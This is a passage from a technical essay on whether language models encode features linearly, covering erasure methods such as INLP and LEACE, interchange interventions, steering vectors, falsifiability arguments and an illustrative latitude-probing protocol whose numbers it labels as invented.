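| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
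| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could decode phrase boundaries well, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process it in an earlier layer. They also report that probe accuracy does not correlate with a feature's importance (rank correlation 0.085). With only six features, however, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence that high probe accuracy does not imply importance.

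BERT's activations have only 768 coordinates, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and had to remove 779 directions for dependency labels. Word accuracy was 8.7 per cent after they removed these directions and 4.7 per cent after they removed 779 random ones, so the comparison gave no evidence that BERT uses the labels. But 779 random directions span the whole space, so the control had removed everything. The INLP directions must have overlapped enough to leave part of the space intact.

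Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per label: the direction from the average activation for all other labels to the average for that label. Removing dependency labels this way lowered word accuracy to 79.5 per cent, and removing fine-grained parts of speech lowered it to 65.4 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions left it at about 94 per cent. This control is informative because so few directions were removed, and it supports the view that the model uses both features.

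*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear erasure, where no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, holds if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because, for the usual convex losses, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average activation. If all classes share that average, the probe can do no better than giving the same answer every time.

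LEACE makes the class averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions in which the class averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. For 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's activations, while INLP removed 360.

Using LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension left the loss at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model uses something in the part-of-speech subspace, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. In Pythia 6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information alone is very unlikely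 to make a model predict worse than a baseline that ignores context, so the erasure probably disrupted other computations too.

The random subspaces do not control for this disruption. Seventeen random directions out of 4,096 contain on average about 0.4 per cent of the activations' variance, while the part-of-speech subspace may contain far more. A stricter control would remove the same share of variance.

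Linear erasure also leaves nonlinear codes intact. In the earlier example, where a coordinate is 0 for statements and −1 or 1 for questions, statements and questions already have the same average. LEACE therefore changes nothing, and a network that squares the coordinate can still tell questions from statements.

### Swapping a component

A swap replaces a value inside the network with the corresponding value from another input. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. The network rotates the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees, adds the two new coordinates and answers "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8.

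The input (0, 1) gives the coordinates (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). If the first coordinate stored p, copying its value from (1, 1) into (0, 1) would change the answer to "true". But the coordinates then sum to only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Rotating the coordinates of (0, 1) back by 20 degrees recovers p and q. Replacing p with its value from (1, 1) and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, and the answer changes to "true". The network therefore stores p along a direction that no single neuron represents.

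Distributed alignment search, proposed by Geiger and colleagues, learns such a rotation by gradient descent. The researcher specifies an algorithm with intermediate variables, then trains the rotation until swapping part of the rotated activation changes the output as the algorithm predicts. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps for which the output matches the prediction. In a network that judged whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" have the same truth value, using the two equalities as the variables gave a score of 100 per cent.

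A subspace can score perfectly without storing the hypothesised variable. Geiger and colleagues also reached 100 per cent on a language task where the variable was whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", but further analysis showed that the subspace stored the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that linear maps can also link causally unrelated features so that those features imitate the hypothesised variable. In one task, a map that combined a rotation with another linear map let the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

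The search trains the rotation to produce the predicted outputs, so an untrained random subspace is too easy to beat as a control. The null distribution has to come from repeating the search, as it does with a search over many probes.

### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention can give misleading results if it changes the target feature too little or other features too much. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in BERT. The model chose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target feature was whether the subject was singular or plural, and the other feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular or plural.

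Probes trained on separate data read both features from the altered activation. Completeness measures how close the probabilities for the target feature come to the intended ones, which are certainty of "plural" after a switch to plural and 50–50 after removal. Selectivity, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's, measures how little the probabilities for the other feature change. Both run from 0 to 1, and their harmonic mean is the reliability. At each method's best setting, the results for the last layer were:

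| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear switch | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear switch | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep moves the activation to the other side of the boundaries that INLP's classifiers find. The nonlinear methods use the gradient of an MLP probe's loss to push the activation towards the other value, while keeping every coordinate within a set distance of where it started. The nonlinear methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but less reliable in layers 10 to 12.

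Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers, but they say their results neither validate nor refute the linear representation hypothesis. That caution is right, because the methods differ in more than linearity. A change tailored to mislead one MLP probe may also mislead the probe that checks it, which would inflate completeness. But the methods ranked the same when linear probes were used for checking, so this inflation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

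Removal scores low on completeness partly because of how completeness is defined. For a feature with two values, completeness is 1 − 2·|p − ½|, where p is the probability that the checking probe gives to "singular". A probe that assigned "singular" a probability of 0.83 for every sentence would produce a completeness of about a third, even though its output carried no information about the subject. Canby and colleagues offer the related explanation that the checking probe was never trained on an activation without number, because every subject in a real sentence has one.

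### Steering vectors and autoencoder features

Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026), tested whether steering vectors match the concept features of sparse autoencoders, using 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. Shukla broke each steering vector down into autoencoder features and checked whether the intended concept's feature was among the top 20. It was for at most 0.4 per cent of concepts, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance after a Bonferroni correction.

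Low statistical power is unlikely to explain this. If the autoencoder has 16,384 features, a common size for this model, chance alone would put the right feature in the top 20 for about 1.2 of the 950 concepts. Six matches would be significant after the correction, and even a true recovery rate of 1 per cent would produce six or more matches about 90 per cent of the time.

One explanation is that the steering vectors are not concept directions. The vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were nearly orthogonal to the concept features. One would expect this if training finds any direction that changes the output, whether or not the network uses it to encode the concept. Vectors from the analytical methods, which do not use gradient training, aligned with some features, but mostly those for formatting and syntax. If the two sets of prompts differ in both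 format and concept, the difference between their average activations will include both.

The other explanation is that autoencoder features are a poor standard. Three of the four autoencoder designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions in artificial data. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) also warns that a feature's label may describe when the feature is active rather than what it causes. Autoencoders are also poorly suited to analysing differences. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes how they rebuild an activation by adding features with non-negative weights, but a steering vector such as "formal minus informal" may need negative ones.

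Both explanations probably contribute. If the steering vectors were exact concept directions and the autoencoder contained 7 per cent of those directions with correct labels, the recovery rate should be near 7 per cent, far above the observed 0.4 per cent. Missing features alone would therefore not explain the result, though wrong labels and negative weights might. It would help to run a positive control that builds vectors from known autoencoder features, adds realistic noise and checks whether the procedure recovers them.

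Shukla presents the study as a test of the linear representation hypothesis, but the concepts could still have their own directions under either explanation. The result is more direct evidence against assuming that a successful steering vector is the direction of the concept it is named after.

### Maps that fit any network

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, so it looks only for variables stored in linear subspaces. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

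- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs have different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The map works like a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so the map can assign that activation any value of the algorithm's variable. After a swap, the map can send the new combination to some activation that produces the required output.

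Experiments showed that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. In one task, the model must complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the correct answer is Juana. The algorithm's variable records the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. On the equality task, the most complex map scored over 80 per cent on small networks with random weights.

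Suppose the null hypothesis is that a network does not implement the algorithm. A test with unrestricted maps rejects this hypothesis even for networks that implement no algorithm, so its false positive rate can approach 100 per cent. If the maps must be linear, the test can fail to reject the null hypothesis. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance on the task. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task.

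Because the test allows only linear maps, it assumes linearity and cannot also establish it. A linear map may fail because the network lacks the variable or stores it nonlinearly. Success shows that a linear subspace was enough for the swaps tested, but the test does not compare it with a nonlinear code. Adding unrestricted nonlinear maps to the comparison does not help, because they can succeed whatever the network does. Sutter and colleagues say that the close match between the linear maps' results and the model's skill inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they cannot justify this intuition formally.

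The same problem affects past searches. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) observes that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable nonlinearly. Most searches had used linear maps, so they could hardly have found such a case.

Testing on new inputs partly solves this problem. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map had low accuracy on the test set, as expected of a lookup table. If a nonlinear map beat the best linear one on new names in a trained network but not in a random one, that would be evidence of a nonlinear code.

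## What would refute a claim of linear encoding

Some versions of the linear representation hypothesis are unfalsifiable, as are claims that allow unrestricted nonlinear maps. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives a practical reason to avoid such claims. Engineers need falsifiable explanations to find and correct the internal cause of a model's error.

### "Some" and "all"

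Lee and colleagues apply Karl Popper's criterion that a scientific hypothesis must be falsifiable, meaning it rules out some possible observation. The "all" version of the hypothesis meets this criterion, because one exception refutes it, but the "some" version is compatible with any number of exceptions.

Taken literally, the "some" version is also no longer a hypothesis, because one good example proves it and the Othello board is one. Researchers disagree instead about how far the examples generalise, and Lee and colleagues give two reasons for caution. First, studies of the "same" feature often examine different things. For gender, one study looked at pairs such as "king" and "queen", and another at whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. Second, models keep changing, so evidence from one may not apply to a successor with different training data. A gender direction in one model's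 last layer therefore gives little support to a paper that steers another model towards honesty in a middle layer.

The "all" version is harder to refute than it looks, because it covers only features that the network uses. A researcher who finds a curved code for some property must also show that later computation depends on that code, as Engels and colleagues did by moving activations around the circle of weekdays.

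### Redefining the feature

A defender of the "all" version can also answer a counterexample by changing the list of features. For example, the circle of weekdays becomes two features, a sine and a cosine, and "black" and "white" in Othello become "mine" and "yours". This always works if there are no limits on what counts as a feature. If we call the value of each coordinate a feature, every activation is exactly a sum of features multiplied by directions, even in a network with random weights.

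In the comments on *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith says that people often retreat to a vaguer definition of "feature". He grants that one could probably describe the circles with one-dimensional features by "adding a lot of epicycles", but he counts the need for them as evidence against the idea. In a later review of the post, he wrote that he should have been more confident and said in the title that the strong hypothesis *is* wrong.

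Some redefinitions are improvements, and evidence other than the probe scores supported "mine" and "yours". But a researcher who finds a new definition by searching the data has to test it on other data, because each definition tried is another chance of a false positive.

### Judging the hypothesis by its predictions

One reply to Lee and colleagues is that a broad idea can be valuable without being falsifiable on its own. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this argument about science. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, he judged research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core that its supporters do not give up, and auxiliary hypotheses that connect the core to observations. For example, Newton's laws imply what we will see in the night sky only when combined with assumptions about the positions and masses of the planets. When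 a prediction fails, astronomers may change those assumptions and keep the laws.

Lakatos did not think this excuses everything. He called a programme progressive if its new versions predict surprising facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if its predictions keep failing or its new versions only explain away bad results afterwards.

In interpretability, the hard core would be that networks encode features as directions. The auxiliary hypotheses would cover which features a network has, where it stores them and how well a given method can find them. When linear probes for black and white failed in Othello, supporters of the programme kept the core and changed the list of features.

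According to Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Chris Olah predicted in advance that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original study, expected the representation to be truly nonlinear. Nanda writes that it "could have gone either way". Olah's prediction was successful in Lakatos's sense, but only modestly, because Nanda learned of it after the result and it did not specify which linear features the network would have.

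Another prediction has less support. Smith points out that strong versions of the hypothesis seem to imply a fixed set of true features, which a large, well-tuned sparse autoencoder should converge on. He knew of no evidence that this convergence happens, even in toy models. Supporters can again blame an auxiliary hypothesis, the assumption that autoencoders can find the true features, since they missed most of the true directions even in artificial data with a linear code. That defence is reasonable, but it also makes autoencoder results weak evidence for the hypothesis.

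Olah would give up the core of the linear representation hypothesis if features did not combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, he writes that it would then be "back to the drawing board". A large interaction between features would therefore matter much more to him than another circular feature.

### A prediction about training data

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked why language models encode some factual relations linearly and others not. Take the relation between musicians and their instruments. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation at "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The relation is linear if a single matrix W and vector b give

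o ≈ W·s + b

for every musician. Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples per relation, using the average rate at which o changes with s. Their main score, which they call causality, is how often they could edit s with this map so that the model named a different musician's instrument.

They expected a relation to be more linear if its subjects and objects often appear together in the training text, as earlier work had found for word vectors. They tested 24 relations in two OLMo models at eight stages of training, and in the finished model GPT-J. Causality correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and objects appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the objects alone. Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose pairs had appeared together, on average, at least about 1,000 times for the larger OLMo model, 2,000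 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo. These thresholds did not depend on the stage of training.

The prediction would have failed if rare relations had been just as linear as common ones, or if the thresholds had shifted during training. Merullo and colleagues also tried a harder prediction. They trained a regression on OLMo that used causality and similar scores to estimate how often a name appears in the training text, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65 per cent of names, compared with 42 per cent for a regression on the model's confidence and accuracy and 31 per cent for always guessing the average frequency. The gain was small from GPT-J to OLMo, with 49 per cent against 41 for both alternatives.

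The main weakness is that frequency also affects whether a model knows a fact, and no edit can work reliably on facts the model has not learned. Separating the two explanations requires relations that the model knows but does not encode linearly, and there were only two clear cases, both rare relations. For example, OLMo could name a star's constellation with 84 per cent accuracy, but causality was only 44 per cent, and these stars and constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. The correlation also counts the same relations at several stages of training, so it rests on fewer independent observations than it may seem to.

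The linear representation hypothesis does not itself imply that frequency matters. Merullo and colleagues added that claim as what Lakatos would call an auxiliary hypothesis, and tested the two together. Frequent relations that GPT-J knows well but that have low causality would refute the frequency threshold of 2,000, though supporters could still keep the core hypothesis. But the added hypothesis lets researchers predict where linear codes should appear, which they cannot do from the claim that "some features" are encoded linearly.

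### Which changes of coordinates leave the claim true

Yao and colleagues use the mathematics of group actions to argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete without a statement of which changes of coordinates leave it true. In the toy layer with cats and happiness, stretching one coordinate widened the angle between the two feature directions without making the probe less accurate. A stretch can also turn a right angle into almost any other angle.

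Suppose a layer encodes a feature a along (1, 1) and a feature b along (1, −1), so the activation is (a + b, a − b). The two directions are at right angles. Now multiply the second coordinate by k. The directions become (1, k) and (1, −k), and the cosine of the angle between them becomes (1 − k²)/(1 + k²):

| k | Feature directions | Cosine | Angle | Weights of the probe for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
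| 1/3 | (1, 1/3) and (1, −1/3) | 0.8 | 37° | (1/2, 3/2) |
| 1 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 90° | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 3 | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | −0.8 | 143° | (1/2, 1/6) |

All three probes recover *a* exactly. If the network's next step is linear, its weights can cancel the stretch, so the same network can appear to encode *a* and *b* in similar, unrelated or nearly opposite directions.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied invertible maps to the activations of trained image classifiers. In a small network for handwritten digits, the map changed the cosines between pairs of activations by 0.13 on average but left every prediction the same. The average overlap between an activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change was 0.72, where overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of different neighbours in both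 lists together. Cain reads this as a change in 28 per cent of the neighbours, but an overlap of 0.72 means that about 8.4 of the ten stayed the same (8.4/11.6), so the typical change is closer to 16 per cent.

Decodability does not have this problem. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that two models whose activations differ only by an invertible linear map have the same linear probing loss on any data. This holds for the best linear probe, but not for one with a penalty on large weights. In the table, the probe for k = 1/3 needs a weight of 3/2 on the second coordinate, while the one for k = 3 needs only 1/6, so the same penalty would raise the first probe's loss more.

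Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the changes that leave them intact:

- Any invertible linear map preserves the number of dimensions that a set of features spans, and whether one subspace contains another.
- Rotations and uniform rescaling also preserve cosines, right angles, nearest neighbours and the leading principal components.
- Rotations alone also preserve lengths and distances, and so the size of a steering vector.

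A claim is stronger if it survives more of these changes. Yao and colleagues note that none of the common versions of the hypothesis depends on angles or lengths, but much of the evidence for them does. For example, a right angle that appears only after whitening is evidence only about the whitened coordinates.

A model's architecture sometimes determines which changes a claim must hold under. An attention head compares a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors at others by taking dot products. In the simplest design, doubling one coordinate of every query and halving the same coordinate of every key leaves all the dot products unchanged but changes the cosines between keys. Yao and colleagues therefore object when researchers use such cosines to explain a model's behaviour. Their example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity, and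 so could discard different tokens in two versions of a model with identical outputs.

The argument is weaker for the main activations of language models. Many models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer uses it. Stretching the activations changes the result of this step in a way that later weights cannot in general undo, so a researcher has some reason to prefer the model's own coordinates there. One can also reply that training produced one particular set of weights, and that the angles are facts about those weights. Yao and colleagues accept this, but point out that such a claim applies only to that training run until someone finds the same geometry in others.

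Allowing every invertible linear map can also make a comparison uninformative. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proves that if a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, any similarity measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same score for every representation. With so few inputs, a linear map can turn almost any set of activations into any other, and a linear function can likewise fit any set of averages.

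### Claims and the results that refute them

"Linearly encoded" can refer to at least six claims, and each has its own null hypothesis:

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Suitable test | Result that refutes the claim | Result often mistaken for a refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can decode the feature | The probe does no better than its baseline | Held-out score against shuffled labels | With ample data, the best linear probe's error is still above the tolerance | An MLP scores higher |
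| The relation is approximately linear | A nonlinear probe wins by at least the margin | Equivalence test | The lower confidence bound on the gap is above the margin | RESET gives a tiny p-value in a huge sample |
| The encoding is additive | The features do not interact | Split-half estimate of the interaction | A large interaction remains after adding features missing from the list | A linear probe fails |
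| The feature is one-dimensional | The average activations lie on one line | Regression of activations on the feature | The averages bend, and no correlated feature explains it | Many different directions decode the feature |
| The model uses the code | Changing the code affects the output no more than a matched control does | Steering, removal or swapping | A complete edit has almost no effect, and no other pathway compensates | One steering vector fails |
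| The claim holds for all features | Every feature on a fixed list passes | The relevant test for each feature, with a correction | A feature that the model uses fails | A feature that the model does not use fails |

For decodability, approximate linearity and use, rejecting the null supports the claim. Refuting one of these claims requires a confidence interval that excludes the values the claim allows. For the other three claims, rejecting the null counts against the claim.

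The claim that a model uses a linearly encoded feature is probably the hardest of these to refute. Méloux and colleagues describe the "hydra effect", in which removing a component that matters leaves a model's behaviour unchanged because other components perform the same function. A researcher who erases a feature at one layer and sees no effect would also have to show that the model could not get the feature from another position or a later layer.

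The results in the last column are often evidence about a different claim in the table. For example, if an MLP scores higher than a linear probe, that may count against approximate linearity but not against decodability.

### A worked example: latitude at one layer

The following illustrative protocol, whose numbers are invented, tests the claim that "latitude is linearly encoded at this layer". The claim is plausible because Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found linear representations of latitude and longitude in Llama 2 and Pythia models. Lee and colleagues report that the probes in that study stopped improving about halfway through the network.

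The researcher fixes the claim in writing before training a probe. The model is Llama 2 7B, and the activation comes from the 16th of its 32 layers, at the last token of a place name in a fixed prompt. The feature is latitude in degrees. The data are 150 places from each of 160 countries, and every country counts equally.

The places are split by country, with 80 countries for training, 20 for choosing penalties and other settings, and 60 for the final test. With a random split, a probe could predict a latitude of about 60 degrees for any town with a Norwegian name, because its training data included other Norwegian towns.

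The tolerance for the linear probe is a typical error of at most 10 degrees, or a mean squared error of 100. The margin for approximate linearity is 10 per cent of the linear probe's squared error. Reducing the squared error by that much would lower a typical error of 10 degrees to about 9.5, an improvement of about 55 kilometres, which is too small to matter for rough geography.

**The probe should beat two baselines.** The easier one guesses the average latitude of the training countries for every place. The harder one shuffles latitudes among the places within each country and retrains the probe, 99 times. Shuffling this way keeps each country's average, so a probe that relies only on which country a place is in will do about as well on the shuffled data as on the real data. If the probe trained on the real latitudes beats all 99, the p-value is 0.01. A comparison with random networks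 is unnecessary because the claim is not about what the network's training contributed.

A specification test compares the linear probe with a nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe is a linear probe plus an MLP, trained on the same countries and tuned equally carefully. For each test country, the researcher records the reduction in squared error from adding the MLP, as a percentage of the linear probe's average error. Suppose these gains have a standard deviation of 30 points across countries. With 60 countries, the standard error of the average gain is 30/√60, or 3.9 points, and the 90 per cent confidence interval is the average plus or minus 6.5 points. The claim of approximate linearity passes if the whole interval is below 10 per cent.

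The margin also limits what the test can distinguish. Suppose the network stores the sine of latitude instead of the latitude in degrees. For places spread evenly between 60° south and 60° north, the best linear fit from the sine to the latitude has a mean squared error of only about 3 square degrees. If the linear probe's total error is 100 square degrees, a perfect nonlinear probe would reduce that by about 3 per cent, so the network would usually count as approximately linear in degrees.

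This stage tests decoding. A claim about encoding would also need the reverse regression, with temperature and other related features included.

Before looking at the test results, the researcher checks the study's power by running the whole comparison on simulated labels. If the simulated relation is exactly linear and the MLP gains nothing on average, the study will find approximate linearity about 82 per cent of the time. If the relation is curved and fully learning the curve would give the MLP a gain of exactly 10 per cent, the study should find approximate linearity only 5 per cent of the time. But if the MLP learns only half of that curve, its average gain is 5 per cent, and the study will wrongly find approximate linearity in about 35 per cent of runs. The researcher would then need a better nonlinear probe before going on. Adding more places per country would hardly increase the power,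 which depends mainly on the number of countries.

A researcher can test the claim by intervening on the model's activations while it answers questions such as "Which city is further north, Oslo or Lima?" The researcher regresses activations on latitude to estimate how the average activation changes per degree, then adds 20 times that vector, rather than the probe's weights, at the name of one city. If the model uses a linear code, it should become more likely to call that city the northern one, by about as much as a real difference of 20 degrees would make it.

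The edit should pass three checks. A separately trained probe should give a latitude 20 degrees higher for the city. The edit should have a larger effect than any of 99 vectors of the same length computed from shuffled latitudes. Answers about which city is further east should stay the same.

The possible verdicts are:

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The linear probe's error is clearly above 10 degrees | Refuted: latitude is not linearly decodable to the stated tolerance |
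| The probe does no better than with shuffled latitudes within countries | Undecided: the probe may recognise only the country |
| The probe passes both checks, and the MLP's gain is 2 per cent (−4.5 to 8.5) | Supported: the relation is approximately linear |
| The same, but the gain is 8 per cent (1.5 to 14.5) | Undecided: there is a curve, but it may be smaller or larger than the margin |
| The same, but the gain is 18 per cent (11.5 to 24.5) | Refuted: the relation is not approximately linear in degrees |
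| Approximately linear, and the edit passes all its checks | Supported: the model uses a linear code for latitude at this layer |
| Approximately linear, but the edit does no better than its controls | Decodable, with use undecided |
| Approximately linear, but the edit also changes answers about east and west | Decodable, with use undecided, because the vector affects more than latitude |

If the claim fails when latitude is measured in degrees, the researcher may suspect that the network uses some other function of latitude. This new hypothesis needs to be tested on places other than the 60 countries that prompted it, because reusing them would count the same evidence twice.
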